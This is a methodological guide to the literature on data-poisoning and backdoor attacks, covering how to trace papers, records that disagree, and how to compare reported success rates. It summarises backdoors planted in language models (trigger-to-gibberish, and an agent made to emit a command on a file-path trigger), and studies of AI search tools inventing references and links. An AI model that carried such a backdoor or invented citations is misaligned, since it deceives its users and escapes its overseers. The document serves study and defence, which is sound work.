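### One search, from 2012 back to 2006 and forward to 2026

A reader who has found ALFA, the label-flipping attack that Xiao, Xiao and Eckert published in 2012, may want to know what came before and after it.

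The timeline in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* presents ALFA as the first indiscriminate attack formulated as a bilevel problem. It describes the earlier attacks as heuristic and traces them back to the three 2006 papers by Perdisci et al., Barreno et al. and Newsome et al. A search for "label flips" would probably have missed all three, because they used the terms "noise injection", "causative" and "delusive".

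A second way to find earlier papers is to start from the follow-up paper by Xiao and colleagues. Its introduction lists only two earlier practical studies of adversarial label noise against SVMs, ALFA and the 2011 paper by Biggio and colleagues. It also cites theoretical work on label errors in the PAC model, and from there a search for "malicious errors" leads to Kearns and Li. A third way is to start from *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, also from 2012, whose references include the work on network anomaly detectors by Rubinstein and colleagues and by Kloft and Laskov.

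Chung and Mok's allergy attack is missing from the timeline, though it also dates from 2006. To find it, the reader would need to search security papers for work on worm signatures, so following references can't replace searching by keyword.

Later papers that cite ALFA include the follow-up SVM paper and *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, which brings the search up to 2022. The list of papers citing the 2011 paper should include Bal and colleagues (2025), who tested its kernel correction. Their title contains "label poisoning", which several newer papers use instead of "label noise". Searching for that phrase finds *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, from 2026.

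This still misses Dey and Islam's 2026 study of how to detect flipped labels, because its main title, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, contains none of the usual words. But the study should be among the papers that cite FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels, because Dey and Islam tested defences against it. Zhao and colleagues discuss FLIP in their section on label attacks.

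### Indexes and code lists in 2026

Many machine-learning papers are free to read on arXiv, a repository where researchers post their own papers. Two free indexes, dblp and ML Anthology, are good for checking bibliographic records. dblp covers computer science and lists authors, titles and venues but not abstracts, so a word search there covers little more than titles. ML Anthology covers machine learning and includes abstracts.

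Papers with Code was once the standard place to find the software for a paper. According to Coursera, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018, Facebook bought it in 2019, and the company, by then called Meta, closed it on July 24, 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) recorded in April that the old address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that the tables of best results are gone. Codesota has an interest in the matter because it presents itself as a successor to Papers with Code.

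A month later Hugging Face began to revive the service at a new address ending in ".co". *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (Rogge, 2026) describes its new search engine, which people can use through the website and AI agents can use through a command-line tool. By August the index held over 110,000 papers, according to a Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 Papers with Code 논문 11만 편의 하이브리드 검색을 만든 방법* (2026).

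The revived site is probably still a poor place to look for early attacks. Rogge, posting earlier as nielz_r in *Reviving Papers with Code*, explained that AI agents were reading the papers and building the tables of results, and had so far covered only high-impact papers with leading results. His examples were all recent models.

Readers looking for working code can consult *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, which compared the available libraries in June 2022. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had the most attacks and defences. It included feature collision, gradient matching, *BadNets*, hidden triggers and the 2012 attack on SVMs, along with defences such as RONI, spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse. SecML had attacks on SVMs, logistic regression and ridge regression. The survey also points to a large collection of models from a NIST competition, each marked as poisoned or clean, for testing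 detectors.

The attacks the survey lists for these two libraries all date from 2012 or later. Anyone repeating an older experiment may have to rebuild the software from the published description, as Perdisci and colleagues did with Polygraph. Zhao and colleagues maintain an online list of newer papers with links to their code and datasets.

### Errors in records and surveys

The SVM paper by Xiao and colleagues is dated August 2014 in the university's record and 2015 in the journal, but it was not posted to arXiv until 2022. A reader who sorts by arXiv date would place it after the 2018 label-cleaning defence, and might think the defence had failed to stop an attack that came before it.

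Online records of the SpamBayes paper, by Nelson and colleagues, differ on its venue and authors. Sciweavers, an academic index, lists it under NSDI, a conference on networked systems. The publisher, USENIX, gives the correct venue, a workshop on internet threats called LEET, but leaves out J. D. Tygar, whom Sciweavers includes as an author. The paper's title page should settle both points.

A web address can mislead readers about where a paper was published. The dblp address for the 2011 paper by Biggio and colleagues suggests the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, but the entry correctly names the Asian Conference on Machine Learning.

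Surveys sometimes misclassify the attacks. Qiu describes the attack on SpamBayes as label flipping, but the attacker's emails were spam and carried the label "spam". A reader who relied on this classification might conclude that label flipping had become less effective, because the later attacks on SVMs changed a much larger share of the training set. Qiu's comparison table also lists the 2012 attack on SVMs as clean-label, although that attack's poison points start with flipped labels.

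A paper can also give a misleading history of its field. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* says that researchers had previously studied poisoning "only for simple anomaly detection methods". But SpamBayes is not an anomaly detector, and the 2008 attack on it fits the paper's own definition of poisoning. The earlier work can't have been unknown, because Blaine Nelson was an author of both papers, and the 2012 paper cites the 2008 one in its next paragraph, on a different point. The sentence probably reflects a narrow idea of what counted as previous work, but someone who took it literally would stop looking for pre-2012 attacks on classifiers.

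### False references from AI search tools

AI search tools can suggest papers that a person would overlook, but some of their references are wrong. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools from mid-2025 on eight research projects. Human experts found 194 papers, and the tools produced 701 references. About 3% of the tools' references were to papers that don't exist. Another 64% were to real papers but had at least one error in the title, author, year, journal, link or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier).

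The 64% includes small errors, and dating the SVM paper by Xiao and colleagues to 2022 would have counted as one. But at most a third of the references were entirely correct, so a bibliography copied from them without checking would have contained many mistakes.

The tools also searched differently from the experts. For each tool, 30% to 36% of the papers on the combined human and AI lists were relevant ones that only the tool had found. The reported overlap between the human and AI lists was below 6%. This figure is probably too low, because Hell and colleagues counted a paper as two references if the expert and the tool put it in different categories, such as "recent" and "highly cited".

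Newer tools seem much better. Hell and colleagues found no errors when they repeated a project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5. That was only one project, in physics, and old security papers with inconsistent records may be harder.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured false links rather than false references. They tested ten tools, and companies have since replaced all of them with newer models. Depending on the tool, 5% to 18% of the links didn't work, and 3% to 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so those pages had probably never existed.

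"Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for simpler search tools. The 10.7% combines only two agents, Google's at 13.3% and OpenAI's at 3.5%, and nearly three quarters of the links came from Google's. It therefore mostly reflects Google's agent and is weak evidence about deep research agents in general.

Published papers also contain false references, so a reference you follow may be to a paper that doesn't exist. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references and estimated that at least 146,932 of those from 2025 were false. Maxim Topaz led a separate audit of biomedical papers, which found that false references had risen from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz told the Chinese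 newspaper 每日经济新闻 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the idea for the audit came from a personal mistake. A chatbot had added a false reference to a commentary while helping to polish it, and Topaz, who studies AI, missed it when checking the references.

The methods of Hell and colleagues and Rao and colleagues can be combined into a short check:

1. Look up the DOI in Crossref, a register of publishers' records, and compare the title, first author, year and journal.
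2. If there is no working DOI, open the link and compare the same details.
3. If the link is dead, look for the address in the Wayback Machine and search for the exact title.
4. If the paper exists, open it and find the passage that supports the claim.

A reference can fail one of these steps and still be real. For example, the publisher's record for the SpamBayes paper gives no DOI, and the Wayback Machine doesn't have a copy of every page. Publishers' sites often block automated checks. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of blocked links in a real browser, 99.7% worked. The fourth step is necessary even when the reference is perfect, because you couldn't tell from a DOI that the emails in the SpamBayes attack had the right labels.

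## How to compare results from different papers

Papers on training-set attacks rarely report directly comparable numbers. They may measure poison in different units, count successes differently and assume attackers with very different powers. The table summarizes one experiment from each of five well-known papers: the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the ALFA label flips, the *BadNets* attack on digits, the single-image test from *Poison Frogs!* and the gibberish backdoor in language models.

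| | Nelson and colleagues, 2008 | Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012 | Gu and colleagues, 2017 | Shafahi and colleagues, 2018 | Souly and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Block legitimate mail in general | Raise overall error | Backdoor | Misclassify one chosen image | Backdoor that produces gibberish |
| Knowledge | Common vocabulary, none of the victim's mail | All the training data and the SVM's settings | Everything, since the attacker runs the training | The pretrained network, not the training data | Nothing about the model or the clean text |
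| What the attacker changes | Adds messages, which the victim labels as spam | Labels only | Adds images with a trigger and a wrong label | Adds an altered image with a correct label | Adds documents with a trigger and gibberish |
| Poison count | 101 | 20 | About 6,700 | 1 | 250 |
| Poison fraction | 1% of messages | 10% of labels | 10% of images | 0.06% of images | 0.00016% of tokens (largest model) |
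| Success measure and result | 36% of legitimate mail misclassified | Test error of 50% on many datasets | Over 99% of triggered images get the attacker's label | All 1,099 targets misclassified, each in a separate attack | Perplexity rises by over 200 after the trigger |
| Clean accuracy | Its fall is the measure of success | Its fall is the measure of success | 99.52%, against 99.50% without poison | Down 0.2 points on average | No accuracy figure; text without the trigger is the control |

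The count for *BadNets* is an estimate. The lowest fraction of poisoned images that Gu and colleagues reported was 10% of the training set, which would mean adding about 6,700 images to MNIST's 60,000. Their other results may come from runs with more poisoned images.

A reader can't conclude from any of the ten possible pairs that one attack is so many times stronger than another. The two indiscriminate attacks are the closest to comparable. Half of the mail in the SpamBayes test was legitimate, so misclassifying 36% of the legitimate mail adds about 18 percentage points to the error on all mail, much less than the 50% error that ALFA caused. But the spam attacker had a poison fraction one-tenth as large, knew nothing about the victim's mail and couldn't choose any labels, so the gap doesn't show that ALFA is the better attack.

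The success rates in *BadNets* and *Poison Frogs!* measure different things. *BadNets* reports how often one model misclassifies images containing the trigger. *Poison Frogs!* reports how often the attack succeeds across many targets, with new poison and a newly trained classifier for each one. If both rates were 60%, the *BadNets* model would misclassify most triggered images, while the *Poison Frogs!* attack would fail for 40% of its targets.

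The two backdoor papers are comparable in a limited way, since both found that a model can learn a backdoor and otherwise behave normally. Readers can't convert one paper's success measure into the other's, because an average rise in perplexity doesn't show how many of the passages turned into gibberish. Souly and colleagues do report a success rate for their other backdoor, which switches the output from English to German. They also report a "clean accuracy", the share of outputs without the trigger that stay in the original language, but a model could score 100% on this measure and still write nonsense.

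Comparisons within a paper are usually much safer than comparisons between papers. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert ran ALFA and random label flips on the same data with the same SVM, so the difference between the two results measures how much the attack gains from choosing which labels to flip.

### Messages, documents and tokens

The 250 documents in the language-model experiment contained 1,680 tokens each on average. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison fraction was

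$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} = \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The spam attack's 1% is about 6,000 times larger, but it is a percentage of messages, not tokens. Going by Nelson and colleagues' token counts, the 101 Usenet attack messages contained about 3.2 times as many tokens as all the original mail, so they made up about 76% of the tokens (3.2/4.2).

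The spam attacker's share of tokens was nearly half a million times the language-model attacker's, but the spam attacker needed fewer items (101 against 250). Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, so when a paper gives only one unit, its attack can seem to need very little poisoned data or a great deal.

Even token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Each poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' experiment had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. That should come to fewer than 800 tokens on average, but they report 1,680. This is probably because they drew the random tokens from one tokenizer and counted the result with another, which split the gibberish into smaller pieces.

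Researchers also disagree about whether to fix the number of poisoned examples or their percentage of the training set. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, argues that percentages are unrealistic for large models, because a fixed percentage of an enormous dataset is more poisoned text than anyone is likely to produce. But *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post about a different attack on language models, reports that 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, and concludes that its attack depends on the percentage. Those two results alone are weak evidence, because they would also fit an attack that had already reached full strength at 2,000 poisoned examples.

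For images, neither the poison count nor the poisoned fraction is enough on its own to compare attacks. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues kept the poison at 1% of the images while they enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor designed by Turner and colleagues rose from 6% to 92%, which reversed the ranking of the two attacks. A paper should therefore give the poison count and the size of the whole training set, from which a reader can work out the fraction.

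### One attempt or 32

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Hu and colleagues' figure of 92.7%, for the largest model and the file-path trigger, is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. If the attempts at each prompt are independent, a reader can work out limits on the success rate of a single attempt from that figure alone.

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt at a particular prompt succeeds. All 32 attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^{32}$, so the chance of at least one success is

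$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

The average of $p$ is lowest when every prompt has the same $p$. Setting the expression equal to 0.927 then gives

$$p = 1 - 0.073^{1/32} \approx 0.079$$

or about 8%. An uneven spread can't give a lower average, because a higher $p$ brings diminishing returns. Raising $p$ from zero to 8% takes the chance of success in 32 attempts from zero to 93%, while raising it from 8% to 16% adds less than seven points.

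At the other extreme, the command could appear in every attempt on 92.7% of the prompts and in none on the rest. The average single-attempt rate would then also be 92.7%. That is the maximum, because a prompt is at least as likely to produce the command in 32 attempts as in one.

The same headline figure is therefore consistent with single-attempt rates from about 8% to 92.7%. If the attempts aren't assumed to be independent, the lower limit drops to 2.9%, the rate if each successful prompt succeeded only once in 32 attempts. The measured single-attempt rate was 50.9%, and it ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across the three training runs. If every prompt had had a 50.9% chance, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded on practically every prompt, so the success rate must have varied a lot between prompts.

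Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt rule by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The rule is reasonable for judging the danger to a company whose staff use the agent all day, but it is less suitable for comparing models because it makes the differences between them look smaller. The 4-billion-parameter model was 1.8 times as vulnerable as the 1.7-billion-parameter model over 32 attempts, but 4.7 times as vulnerable on a single attempt.

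A control also has to use the same counting rule as the result it is compared with. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare-string trigger, poisoned models wrote the command in at most 0.06% of single attempts. At that rate, up to 1.9% of prompts could produce the command at least once in 32 attempts. With the trigger, the smallest model's success rate was 2.1% over 32 attempts. That is 35 times 0.06%, but it might be barely higher than a control also counted over 32 attempts.

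The definition of success matters less here. Hu and colleagues didn't run the commands, but another AI model judged that 98.5% of those produced after the file-path trigger would have worked as written, compared with 93.7% for the rare string.

### Retesting the attacks under the same conditions

The most useful comparisons come from researchers who rerun several attacks themselves. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) began by rebuilding the original tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10. They chose targets and classes at random and ran 100 trials of each attack, whereas the original papers on feature collision and convex polytope had used 30 and 50 trials on a few pairs of classes. They then changed one condition at a time. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

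| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt original test | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Usual training algorithm and data augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
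| Attacker doesn't know the victim's network | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Target image mirrored | 7 | 40 | – | – |

For two of the unchanged figures, the original test already met the condition. In the convex polytope test, the victim was a ResNet-18, and in the clean-label backdoor test, the attacker didn't know the victim's network. Otherwise, nearly every change reduced the success rate, often drastically. The last row matters for attacks on physical objects, since a car or a face never looks exactly the same in two photographs.

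Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that some "clean-label" images were visibly altered. The feature collision attack had made one picture of a cat unrecognisable, and the convex polytope attack had covered an aeroplane in noise. Allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8 prevents this but also weakens the attacks, as the table shows.

They then built a benchmark, a standard test for all the attacks, and added bullseye polytope and gradient matching (the method from *Witches' Brew*). The benchmark fixes these conditions:

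- Every attack faces the same randomly chosen targets and starts from the same images.
- No pixel value changes by more than 8 out of 255.
- Backdoor triggers are patches of 5 by 5 pixels.
- Victims train with the usual algorithm and data augmentation.
- In the transfer test, a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 gets a new last layer, trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 are poisoned.
- In the from-scratch test, the victim trains on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 500 are poisoned.

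In both tests, 1% of the images are poisoned. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over 100 trials. The from-scratch test uses three network designs.

| Attack | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 |
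| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

Feature collision's success rate thus fell from 92% in its rebuilt original test to 22%, and to almost nothing on networks trained from scratch. Part of this fall comes from allowing fewer poisoned images. The original test allowed 50, and when Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed 250 in the transfer test, or 10% of the data, feature collision again succeeded 93% of the time against a known network. Against unknown networks it succeeded only 17% of the time, but this rose to 69% when the attacker prepared the poison on several networks at once. The low scores in the third column of the table are therefore partly due to preparing the poison on only one network.

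Gradient matching scored 45% on ResNet-18, half of what Geiping and colleagues had reported for the same design. They had allowed pixel changes twice as large, which probably explains much of the difference. Gradient matching scored only 8% on VGG11, an older design, so its average of 26% doesn't show how widely the results varied.

The ranking of the attacks isn't stable either. On the 200-class TinyImageNet dataset, bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time against models trained from scratch, and gradient matching 32%. Each figure comes from only 25 trials and has a standard error of about ten points, so the difference means little. Even with 100 trials, the gap between 22% and 33% in the first results column is less than two standard errors if the trials are independent.

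Anyone quoting this benchmark should note which table a number comes from. The transfer-test figures above come from the paper's main results, but its appendix gives 16% instead of 22% for feature collision against a known network. The text also gives 19% for convex polytope with the usual training methods, while an appendix table gives 12%.

### Comparing attacks together with defences

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to defences. Its software includes 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences. The paper reports 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, across four image datasets, four network designs and five poison fractions from 0.1% to 10% of images.

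They also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly, because a defence can stop a model from giving the attacker's label without making it give the right one. In their tests, this happened more often on datasets with more classes.

Wu and colleagues also use a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

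where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success rate and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ the fall in clean accuracy. Suppose that a defence cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 88%. Its score is $(0.90 - 0.05 + 1)/2$, or 0.925. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, so 0.6 is close to useless and not "60% effective". A defence that wrecks the model can also score about 0.5, because the two falls cancel out.

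One result from Wu and colleagues shows that it is risky to compare defences at a single poison fraction. Without a defence, more poison generally gave the attacker more success. But when the defender fine-tuned the model on a few clean images, the attacker's success rose with the poison fraction and then dropped sharply. Against the clean-label backdoor, fine-tuning worked much better at 10% poison than at 5%. The researchers suggest that the model trained on more poison had learned the clean data less well, so fine-tuning changed it more. Its accuracy on the clean images used for fine-tuning was 92%, compared with 99% for the model trained on 5% poison.

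The setting may partly explain this. The clean-label backdoor poisons only images of the target class, and each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so poisoning 10% of the training set means altering every image in that class. Whatever the reason, a defence tested only against a heavily poisoned model could look much stronger than it would against an attacker who poisons fewer images.

Most of the defences easily removed the *BadNets* backdoor, but the blended trigger that Chen and colleagues introduced the same year was still hard to remove. Success against *BadNets* alone is therefore weak evidence that a new defence works well. Most defences also did noticeably worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets.

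### Label flips and backdoors in one experiment

Khan and Abusaqer compared two kinds of attack under nearly identical conditions. They applied random label flips and a *BadNets*-style backdoor to the same three classifiers and two image sets, poisoning 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. Across all 18 combinations, the backdoor succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.3 points. Label flipping lowered it by at most 7.05 points.

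They conclude that the backdoor is the more dangerous attack, but the results don't establish that. A fall of seven points affects ordinary users immediately, while a backdoor does nothing until somebody supplies the trigger. The labels were also flipped at random, so the experiment compares a deliberate backdoor with the weakest form of label flipping. And because the backdoor was already nearly perfect at 5%, or 400 images, the results don't show how few images it needs.

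The comparison between classifiers is more informative because it shows that a classifier can resist one kind of attack and still be vulnerable to another. The random forest had the highest clean accuracy on both datasets and lost at most 0.75 points to label flips. But on MNIST it was the only classifier on which the backdoor worked every time, at all three poison fractions.

### Are the threat models realistic?

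Standard conditions make results comparable, but they may still assume an implausible attacker. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, list impractical threat models first among the field's open problems. Their example is an indiscriminate clean-label attack from 2019 that works only if the attacker controls the entire training set, when a real attacker would probably control only a few examples. They add that the more effective and stealthy attacks often require optimisation that takes too much computation for large models, and they want researchers to consider the constraints of real applications more.

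To gauge how much of a training set an outsider could control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and checked where the first 100 results came from. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of the 100 images, depending on the class. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, an attacker who poisoned 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of the whole. This was a small check on one search engine, and a company that buys expired domains could control several sources at once, but the results suggest that a 1% poisoning budget is generous.

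The real incidents that Cinà and colleagues cite were also much cruder than the published attacks. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from its conversations with users, who didn't need access to the model's weights or have to solve a bilevel optimisation problem.

The usual reply is that unrealistically strong attacks are useful for testing defences. A defender doesn't know what the next attacker will know, and a defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge should also hold against one who knows less. Cinà and colleagues accept much of this. They say that researchers should ideally test defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows how the defence works, and that few have done so. For example, an attacker who expects Neural Cleanse can make the trigger harder to reconstruct by adding correctly labelled images that contain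 it. In their view, a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance offers only minor additional protection.

The two positions are compatible, because the same number can be used to test a defence or to estimate the risk to a real company. Giving the attacker extra knowledge makes the test harder but still useful. The reply usually fails, though, when the attacker has unlimited control over the data. Most defences need some honest data to compare the poison with, so an attacker who controls every training example will defeat nearly all of them, and the test no longer separates good defences from bad ones.

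### A checklist for comparing two results

1. Check that both attacks have the same goal: more errors in general, an error on one chosen input, or a backdoor.
2. Write down the poison count and the size of the training set for each, in the same unit.
3. Compare what the attackers knew, whether they chose the labels, and how far they could alter each item.
4. Check whether the victim trained from scratch, and whether it used ordinary methods such as data augmentation.
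5. Find out what each success rate is a percentage of (inputs to one model, or separate training runs) and how many attempts counted as one.
6. Compare each result with its own control, counted by the same rule.
7. Treat a difference of less than about two standard errors as a tie.
8. If the papers differ on several of these points, look for a benchmark that has run both attacks.
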